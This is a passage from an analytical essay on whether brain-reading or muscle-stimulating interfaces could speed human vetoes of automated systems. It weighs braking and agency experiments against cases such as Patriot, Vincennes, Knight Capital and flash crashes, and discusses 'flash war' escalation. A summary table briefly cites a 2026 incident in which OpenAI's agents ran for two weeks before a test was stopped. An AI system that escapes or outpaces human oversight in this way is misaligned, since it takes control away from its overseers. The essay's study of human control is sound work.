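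The 600 ms is the length of the period that gave the best classification, not how long before each stop a car would have received its first reliable warning. The 130 ms from Berlin is the difference between two detection systems, one of which could already use the driver's release of the accelerator. To get a comparable number, Nguyen and Chung would have had to test their system against one that read only the pedals.

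The way they tested the program also made it look better than it was. They mixed all the one-second stretches together before dividing them into training and test sets. Because a new stretch started every 62.5 ms, neighboring stretches shared about 94 percent of their data, so many in the test set were nearly identical to ones the program had already seen.

The system was also right about 91 percent of the time in a separate ten-minute drive, which is better evidence that it works. But overall accuracy doesn't measure how early the detections came, and it can be high despite many false alarms. For one driver, the program correctly recognized 91.8 percent of the stretches of normal driving. It made eight decisions a second, so a car that acted on each one would have braked by mistake about 40 times a minute.

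In an average stop, 600 ms before braking is only 280 ms after the pedestrian appeared. That is enough time for the brain to recognize a person in the road, but perhaps not to choose braking over swerving.

### How late a person can still cancel

A driver may start to brake and then notice a motorcycle close behind, or see that there is room to steer around the obstacle. Blankertz told Scientific American that the EEG did not show when a driver had finally decided, so a system might respond to an intention that the driver was about to drop.

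In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a game to find out how late people can still cancel a movement. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes it, players waited about two seconds after a green light came on, then could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before the light turned red. At first the red light came at random. A computer learned to recognize each player's readiness potential from these rounds, and in later rounds it turned the light red when it detected that the player was about to move.

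Players could cancel the movement only if the red light came more than 200 ms before the movement would have started. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett that put this point of no return at about 130 ms before the movement.

These figures do not mean that a movement can no longer be stopped 130 or 200 ms before it begins. The players had to see the red light and then stop, which takes people 200 to 250 ms in stop-signal experiments. Someone who changes their mind without a signal may be able to stop later. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* found that people sometimes stopped after the force of their hand on a sensor had begun to change, as long as the change had not passed a threshold. Jana and colleagues saw the same pattern in muscle activity.

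A machine that acts on the first sign of an intention takes away this chance to cancel. If a car really braked 600 ms before the driver's foot moved, it would do so about 400 ms before the latest moment at which she could have responded to a new danger. If it waited until 200 ms before the movement, she would keep that chance, but the car could save no more than 200 ms. The computer's own processing time would reduce this further. (It took about 48 ms for each decision in Nguyen and Chung's system.)

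Mirabella (2012), in *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces*, argues that people rely on being able to cancel pending actions because they cannot predict what will happen between deciding to move and moving. His example is a pedestrian who must stop mid-step when a car suddenly appears. Any device that turns brain signals into actions therefore needs to recognize cancellations as well as intentions.

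A designer can also limit what a system does at the first sign of an intention. Blankertz and colleagues suggest that a car might tighten the seat belts early. If the driver then decides not to brake, the car can loosen them again.

### Moving the finger for the person

Some researchers have tried to speed up the movement itself. Electrical muscle stimulation sends a current through the skin to make a muscle contract, so a computer can move a person's finger before the person does. This raises the question of whether people still feel that they acted, a feeling psychologists call the *sense of agency*.

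In *Preemptive Action* (2019), Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes asked 12 people to tap a touchscreen with the ring finger as soon as a target appeared. In each trial, a pulse to the forearm also made the finger tap, at a random time between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after. Motors vibrating against the arm hid the tingling of the pulse. The participants then rated the tap on a scale from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

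When the pulse made people tap up to 80 ms sooner than they normally would, the average rating was 5.1. When it made them tap about 160 ms sooner, the rating fell to 1.9. The team described the decline with a curve, which can be written as

A = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (g − t₀)))

where A is the sense of agency from 0 to 1, g is the time gained in milliseconds, t₀ is the gain at which A has fallen to one half, and k sets how steeply it falls. (The published formula has the opposite sign in the exponent, but the published graph falls as the gain rises.) For all participants together, t₀ was 77.6 ms and k was 0.017. The curve gives 0.79 with no gain, 0.49 with a gain of 80 ms and 0.20 with a gain of 160 ms.

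The team recommended a gain of 80 ms as a compromise, which meant sending the pulse 160 ms after the target appeared. In a second experiment with 12 new people, the pulse made them tap faster than they did on their own. But their fingers moved about as fast when they relaxed and let the machine do the tapping. They then gave an average rating of 1.1, so they claimed the movement as theirs only if they had also been trying to make it.

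The person's decision was therefore no faster than before. The computer controlled when the target appeared, and only one response was possible. A machine with that information can act without a person's finger. If a machine used an operator's finger to press an approval button in this way, she might sincerely believe she had approved an action that the machine had chosen and carried out.

Later work suggests that the sense of agency may disappear with a smaller speedup. *Primed Action* (Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes, 2025) cites a study in which people felt no control in half of the trials when the stimulation made them about 40 ms faster. It also reports that Kasahara's method works much less well when the stimulation conflicts with the person's intention, for example when the person decides not to press. Ratings like these depend partly on what else people experience in the same experiment,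 so the 40 and 80 ms figures are hard to compare.

Tanaka and colleagues tried a gentler method, a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. The pulse was too weak to move the hand but strong enough to make the brain cells there respond more easily. The 12 participants kept nearly all of their sense of agency. Reaction time showed no reliable change in the main statistical test, but was about 8 ms faster in a second analysis that accounted for differences between trials.

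Training with muscle stimulation gives a similar gain. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021) found in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* that people reacted 8.1 ms faster right after the training, with the stimulation switched off.

In *myo action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system that leaves the decision to the person. It records the user's muscle activity and stimulates the muscle only once that activity shows an intention to move. It therefore does not move a user who has decided not to act, but it cannot start until perception, decision and the first part of the movement are over.

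### Signals from implants

Electrodes on or inside the brain pick up clearer signals than electrodes on the scalp, so an implant might detect an intention or an error more accurately. Surgeons have put these implants mainly in people with paralysis or other conditions that make it hard to move or communicate. The patients use them to control things such as a computer cursor.

In *Detection of Error Related Neuronal Responses Recorded by Electrocorticography in Humans*, Milekovic, Ball and colleagues (2013) used electrodes on the surface of the human brain to study its responses to two kinds of error in using these interfaces. In an execution error, the cursor noticeably departs from the movement the user intended. In an outcome error, the user fails to reach the goal, for instance by selecting the wrong letter.

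Execution errors are the more useful kind to detect quickly, because the computer can still correct the movement. *Error detection and correction in intracortical brain–machine interfaces controlling two finger groups* (Wallace, Benyamini and colleagues, 2023) describes work on correcting them with electrodes inside the brain. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released before peer review, goes further, using activity from before an error to reduce cursor errors in people with implants.

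If the brain activity changes before the cursor goes wrong, a computer could in principle respond sooner than it can to an ErrP. But this applies to a person steering the cursor, and someone watching a missile battery or a trading program is not steering it, so there may be no such activity to detect before the machine makes a mistake.

An implant would also be a poor replacement for a working hand at present. Gontier and colleagues write that even the best systems fall short of able-bodied performance at cursor control. An operator who can use a mouse would need brain surgery to switch to an implant, and would probably become less accurate.

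### Which part of the reaction becomes shorter

The experiments measure the time gained in different ways, so the figures in the table are not strictly comparable.

| Method | Time gained | Compared with | What makes the response faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG and leg-muscle signals during emergency braking | About 130 ms | A computer that reads only the pedals | The computer does not wait for the foot |
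| EEG alone during emergency braking | 200 ms, with many errors | The first movement of the brake pedal | The computer does not wait for the foot |
| Muscle stimulation | 80 ms, with about half the sense of agency | The person's own tap | The computer moves the finger |
| Weak magnetic stimulation | About 8 ms, if any | A magnetic pulse to another part of the brain | The brain may start the movement sooner |
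| Training with muscle stimulation | 8 ms | The same people before training | Uncertain |

The most reliable savings from reading an intention are thus a little over a tenth of a second. By the time the EEG reveals an emergency stop, the driver has already seen the brake lights and is preparing to move the leg. The savings therefore come almost entirely from the delay in the nerves and muscles and the time the foot needs to move.

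Detecting the intention early would probably save less than 130 ms on a veto, because an operator with a finger resting on a stop button has less movement to make than a driver who has to lift a foot from one pedal and press another. Even in the car, roughly half a second would pass between the brake lights coming on and the computer detecting the driver's response.

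## What the cases share, and where a neural link could fit

Reading a driver's intention from the brain saved about 130 ms in the Berlin braking experiments. Whether that would have helped a Patriot crew or Knight Capital's technicians depends on how much time they had and what went wrong. In the table, 550 ms is the average time a person takes to choose between two buttons.

| Case | Time window | What a person needed | What failed | Who set the rules |
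|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for a stale share quote | A few ms | 550 ms to cancel it | Reaction | Exchanges and trading firms |
| Short price jump | 413 ms on average | 550 ms, plus time to judge the cause | Reaction, and loose limits on orders | Regulators and traders |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About 4.5 minutes | Minutes to find the cause | Understanding | A mutual fund, trading firms and CME |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Seconds to disconnect the program | Understanding, and a limit that nothing enforced | Knight |
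| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Long enough for the computer to reclassify the jet | Preset criteria and understanding | The Army and Patriot's designers |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds | Time to check the target's speed | Understanding, in great haste | Army commanders |
| USS Stark, 1987 | Under 5 minutes | Seconds to change the gun's mode | Understanding | The ship's officers |
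| Trophy, rocket from 100 m | Under 330 ms | 550 ms | No failure, but too fast for a veto | Designers and commanders |
| Phalanx, supersonic missile | 500 to 700 ms | 550 ms, if the operator already knows the facts | No failure, but barely time for a veto | The Navy and the ship's crew |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 min 40 s | Seconds to read the altitude | Understanding | The captain and his superiors |
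| USS Gettysburg, 2024, second shot | About a minute | A message from someone who knew | Understanding | The captain |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | About 2 minutes | Up to an hour to start filtering | Number of decisions, and unpatched machines | The owners of each network |
| Record traffic flood, 2025 | 35 s | Longer than that to check the alert | No failure, but too many floods for people to judge | Cloudflare |
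| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Two weeks | Minutes to stop the test | Understanding | OpenAI |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | None once a computer had the file | About ten minutes to repair each computer | A faulty rule, sent to everyone at once | CrowdStrike |

The idea that people were removed because they react too slowly fits the races for stale quotes, the short price jumps, Trophy, and Phalanx against a supersonic missile. Each leaves less than about 0.7 seconds to respond, which can be too short even for a well-informed person.

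The Slammer worm and the traffic floods were mainly problems of scale. An engineer might have blocked Slammer on her own network within a couple of minutes, but thousands of networks with different owners needed to block it at the same time.

In most of the other cases, people had between a few seconds and two weeks to act, but did not accurately understand what was happening. A shortage of time can also cause this, as it did for the crew that fired on the Tornado. But that crew needed many more seconds, and a faster way to send a veto would not have given them that much time.

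Counting the rows would give a misleading picture of automation in general. Designers removed people early from systems where they were too slow, so few accidents in those systems involve a slow operator. Accidents blamed on people come mostly from systems that still have human operators.

People set the rules in every case, though often not the people operating the systems. The Patriot crew had not chosen the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, and Knight's technicians had not decided to leave the trading limit disconnected.

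### When 130 milliseconds would matter

Let T be the time a veto takes with a button, s the time a neural link saves and W the time window. The link changes the outcome only if

T − s < W < T

A neural link changes the outcome only when the window for a veto is too short for a button but long enough for the link. If a button press takes 550 ms (T) and the link saves 130 ms (s), the window has to be between 420 and 550 ms. These figures favor the link, because the 130 ms comes from drivers who had to move a foot between pedals, which takes longer than pressing a button. The system that used error-related potentials (ErrPs) to correct the robot Baxter was slower than a button.

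| Case | Time window | Button, 550 ms | Neural link, 420 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale quote | A few ms | Too late | Too late |
| Trophy | Under 330 ms | Too late | Too late |
| Average price jump | 413 ms | Too late | Too late by 7 ms |
| One traffic flood after another | 440 ms each | Falls behind | Just keeps up |
| Phalanx, target at 1,000 m/s | 500 ms | Too late by 50 ms | In time |
| Phalanx, target at 700 m/s | 714 ms | In time | In time |
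| Every longer case | Seconds to weeks | In time, if the person knows what is wrong | The same |

Phalanx falls within the band only when the target takes 420 to 550 ms to cover the last 500 meters before the gun fires. That is a speed of about 910 to 1,190 meters per second, roughly three times the speed of sound. No aircraft flies that fast just above the sea, so an operator would almost never have a reason to veto the shot. A friendly jet at 250 meters per second would take two seconds to cover the same distance, which is long enough for the operator to press a button.

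The average interval between traffic floods falls in the band, but the floods don't arrive at even intervals. An analyst who took 420 ms to answer each one would be busy 95 percent of the time. If floods came at random and her speed varied as much as in the letter task, each flood would wait an average of about five seconds before she got to it, according to a standard queueing formula. A second analyst with an ordinary button would shorten the queue much more than the link would.

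Some price jumps last a little longer than average and would also fall in the band. But a trader would have to know from the first few price changes that the jump was a mistake.

One person's reaction times vary, so the band has no sharp edges. If they follow a bell curve with the 162 ms standard deviation from the letter task, 38 percent of button presses would arrive within a 500 ms window, compared with 69 percent of signals from the link. The gain is greatest at 485 ms, where the link would allow 31 more vetoes in 100 to arrive in time. It drops below 10 in 100 when the window is shorter than about 235 ms or longer than about 735 ms. The lower limit is too low, because a bell curve predicts more very fast answers than people actually give.

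If movement took no time, an operator with a finger on the button would save only 100 ms. The veto would still take 450 ms, so the band would be 450 to 550 ms. Phalanx against a target at 1,000 meters per second would remain in that band, but the floods would fall outside it.

An operator who has to reach for the button would gain more from a neural link. If reaching across a console and pressing takes one second, removing the movement cuts the time to veto from 1,450 ms to 450 ms. The slower of the two supersonic targets would then fall in the band too. But moving the button under the operator's finger would save 900 of those 1,000 ms without a neural link.

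Either way, a person still needs time to find out that the machine is wrong. The 130 ms saved is about 0.2 percent of the minute the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado, and 0.06 percent of the time Captain Rogers had on Vincennes.

A neural link is a better fit for a worker who is watching a robot arm while their hands are full. The arm can make a sudden, visible mistake, leaving about half a second to stop it, and a false stop does little harm. None of the trading, missile defense or network cases meets all of these conditions.

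### The argument for linking people to machines

Elon Musk, who founded the brain implant company Neuralink, argues in a 2024 interview that people communicate too slowly to work closely with AI (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He estimates that a person sends less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. To an AI that can send trillions of bits per second, he says, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree." He thinks implants might reach a million bits per second in five years. People would then supply what he calls a "source of will" for machines that do most of the thinking.

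Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information sent per second, but a veto is a single bit, which a button already has enough bandwidth to send. A veto depends on delay, and more bandwidth doesn't necessarily reduce delay. A ship full of hard drives carries an enormous amount of data but takes weeks to deliver the first byte.

Musk has also predicted that within a few years a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a professional gamer (Ma, 2024, *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*). This claim is more directly about reaction speed, but unlike the Patriot crews in Iraq, a gamer has a familiar task and clear feedback.

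More bandwidth from machine to brain might still help if it let people understand a situation sooner. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2020 study for the research organization RAND, Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels suggest that an AI could one day send its analysis of a drone's data straight to the relevant part of an operator's brain. They write that if war becomes too fast for unaided people, such interfaces may be "the only way to have humans remain effectively engaged."

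The RAND team tested demand for the technology in a one-day game in July 2018. Officers and technical experts were given poker chips representing imagined brain-interface tools and chose which to use to clear a building and escape an ambush. They favored help with decisions, direct control of machines and improved physical abilities. The game shows what the players would want if the tools worked. When the enemy had automatic weapons, the players questioned whether an interface could overcome the limits on human decision time.

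Binnendijk and colleagues also describe practical problems. Most implanted sensors last only two to five years, the software that interprets the signals needs regular recalibration, and an enemy might jam or hack the link.

*Human Augmentation* (2021), which the UK Ministry of Defence wrote with the German military's planning office, argues that war is becoming too fast for people to observe and decide, giving the example of a missile that flies a mile every second. The report, which is not official policy, expects brain interfaces combined with machine learning to make decisions faster and better. *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021), by the campaign group Drone Wars, quotes a later passage from the report about networking commanders' brains with headquarters.

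A missile flying at a mile per second travels about 210 meters in 130 ms. If radar detects it 100 km away, the defenders have about a minute, and they spend nearly all of it deciding what the object is. The argument therefore depends on whether an interface could improve understanding, and there is little evidence that it could. Binnendijk and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which interfaces may have made decisions faster and more accurate, but say that sending detailed information into the brain is not yet feasible.

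The newsletter writer mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, doubts that more channels into the brain would make people more capable, because bonobos take in about as much information as humans do. A clearer display, like the one Admiral Crowe proposed after the Vincennes shootdown, can sometimes serve the same purpose as a neural link.

### Does a response count as judgment before the person has thought?

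The UK Ministry of Defence cites Stanislav Petrov as perhaps the most profound example of the value of human judgment. Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, tells the story on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Petrov knew the satellites were new and might not work, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50–50.

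The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* asks what might have happened if Petrov had been more closely connected to the computer. His screen was flashing a launch warning in red, so a device that read his first reaction would probably have detected alarm. But he doubted the warning because of what he knew about satellites and strategy, and because of a phone call.

Experts often judge correctly before they can explain why. A chess grandmaster can see at a glance that her king is in checkmate, without deliberating or guessing. A neural link that picked up a trained operator's instant recognition would carry some of the operator's expertise.

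That works for positions like those she has seen thousands of times. Operators rarely get such practice with the failures that matter, and an ErrP may show only that something surprised them. An involuntary response could reasonably be used to pause a machine briefly so that a person can judge, as long as pausing is safe, but treating it as approval to fire would be much harder to defend.

Binnendijk and colleagues raise a similar doubt, although their study is broadly favorable to brain interfaces. They question whether a decision made fast enough to keep up would leave room for moral judgment. They also warn that it may be harder to assign responsibility when people and machines share a decision. For example, a soldier must refuse an illegal order, but it is unclear how that duty would apply to an instruction received through an implant.

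There are ways to involve people without a neural link, and some give them much more time. Someone who favors the link could therefore not defend it just by arguing that the alternative is a machine with no person involved.

### Other ways to keep human judgment

People can spend weeks on a rule that a machine then applies in microseconds. A preset block stopped more than half of the Citigroup trader's mistaken order before anyone noticed the error. The Tornado shootdown shows the limit of this approach, because the Patriot crew could not correct criteria that were too broad for Iraq. Still, when there is less than about half a second to act, a rule set in advance is the only one of these methods that gives a person any influence before the machine acts.

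A forced pause gives people time during the event. CME's halt ended the E-mini's fall in the Flash Crash, but the many trading pauses on August 24, 2015, left market makers without the prices they needed. A pause also requires an authority that everyone obeys, so it can't be used to delay an incoming missile.

If an action can be reversed, the machine can act first and people can review it later, as the exchanges did when they canceled trades after the Flash Crash. This approach can fail, as it did with the CrowdStrike update, because the crashed computers could not receive the correction.

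A crew may be able to abort a missile after launch, which adds the flight time to the window for intervening. The first missile from the Vincennes took about 21 seconds from launch to impact, roughly 160 times the time a neural link would save.

The evidence that aborting works in practice is weak. According to The Washington Times, the second missile from Gettysburg deactivated before impact, but it is unclear whether anyone aborted it. Nobody aborted the interceptors fired at Nathan White's F/A-18, because the soldiers believed they were shooting at a missile.

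Aborting a shot and reversing a trade both depend on someone realizing that the machine was wrong, within seconds for an abort and within hours for a reversal.

### When automatic systems fight each other

These remedies work best when one organization controls the machines or everyone obeys the same authority, and neither is true in a war. Scharre fears that opposing automatic systems could escalate a conflict before people can intervene. He calls this a "flash war", by analogy with flash crashes.

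Machines already control some air and missile defense. Scharre expects their role to grow over several decades, until swarms of drones on both sides fight too fast for people to direct. Commanders who distrust their own automatic systems may adopt them anyway if the enemy's are faster, much as trading firms had to keep paying for speed. Neither side can know beforehand how its systems will react to the other's. Exchanges can halt trading when algorithms interact badly, but Scharre sees no good way to pause a war.

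Suppose each side's drones answer every shot with two of their own, and one drone fires by mistake. The other side fires 2 shots, the first side answers with 4, and the tenth reply is 1,024 shots. If each reply takes a second, the tenth comes within ten seconds of the mistake. A commander who needs 30 seconds to understand the first shot would still need 29.87 seconds with a neural link.

Scharre also argues that people can follow vague orders. A soldier can make sense of an order to defend himself without starting a war, but Scharre is unsure whether an AI would understand the consequences the same way.

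No flash war has happened, so the argument relies heavily on the comparison with markets. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania makes the same comparison. It describes high-frequency trading programs as the main drivers of the 2010 crash, a stronger claim than either the regulators or Kirilenko and colleagues made.

Weapons also take time to reach their targets. If each reply in the drone example took five minutes to arrive, and neither side answered until it was hit, ten replies would take 50 minutes and people could step in. A flash war is therefore more plausible at short range or in cyberspace than between distant missile forces. Travel time is less reassuring if the rules call for a reply to a launch instead of a hit, or if a fast cyber exchange disrupts a nuclear warning system and looks like the start of an attack.

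Others think automation could make escalation less likely. An article in The Forge, an Australian defense publication, describes the view that these systems are not escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk, but it argues the opposite. A government may find it easier to overlook a lost drone than a dead crew, but it may also take more risks if it stands to lose only drones.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, discusses his argument that two competing views of AI and stability may both be right, at different stages of the technology, in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he has also warned that fighting at machine speed can mean losing faster as well as winning faster.

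Keeping people in the loop might not prevent a flash war either. Wiley (2018), a US Navy submarine commander, imagined one in which American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange less than two hours after a crisis begins, though neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely such a war is, but it describes a danger that Scharre's argument can obscure. Leaders could approve each step because their technology has left them too little time to question it.

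Governments could agree on some precautions beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 agreement between the US and Soviet navies to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. Countries would share information about the military AI systems they deploy, so that an accident would be less likely to look like an attack. Such an agreement could help leaders interpret the first shot, but it could not stop automated systems from responding to it.
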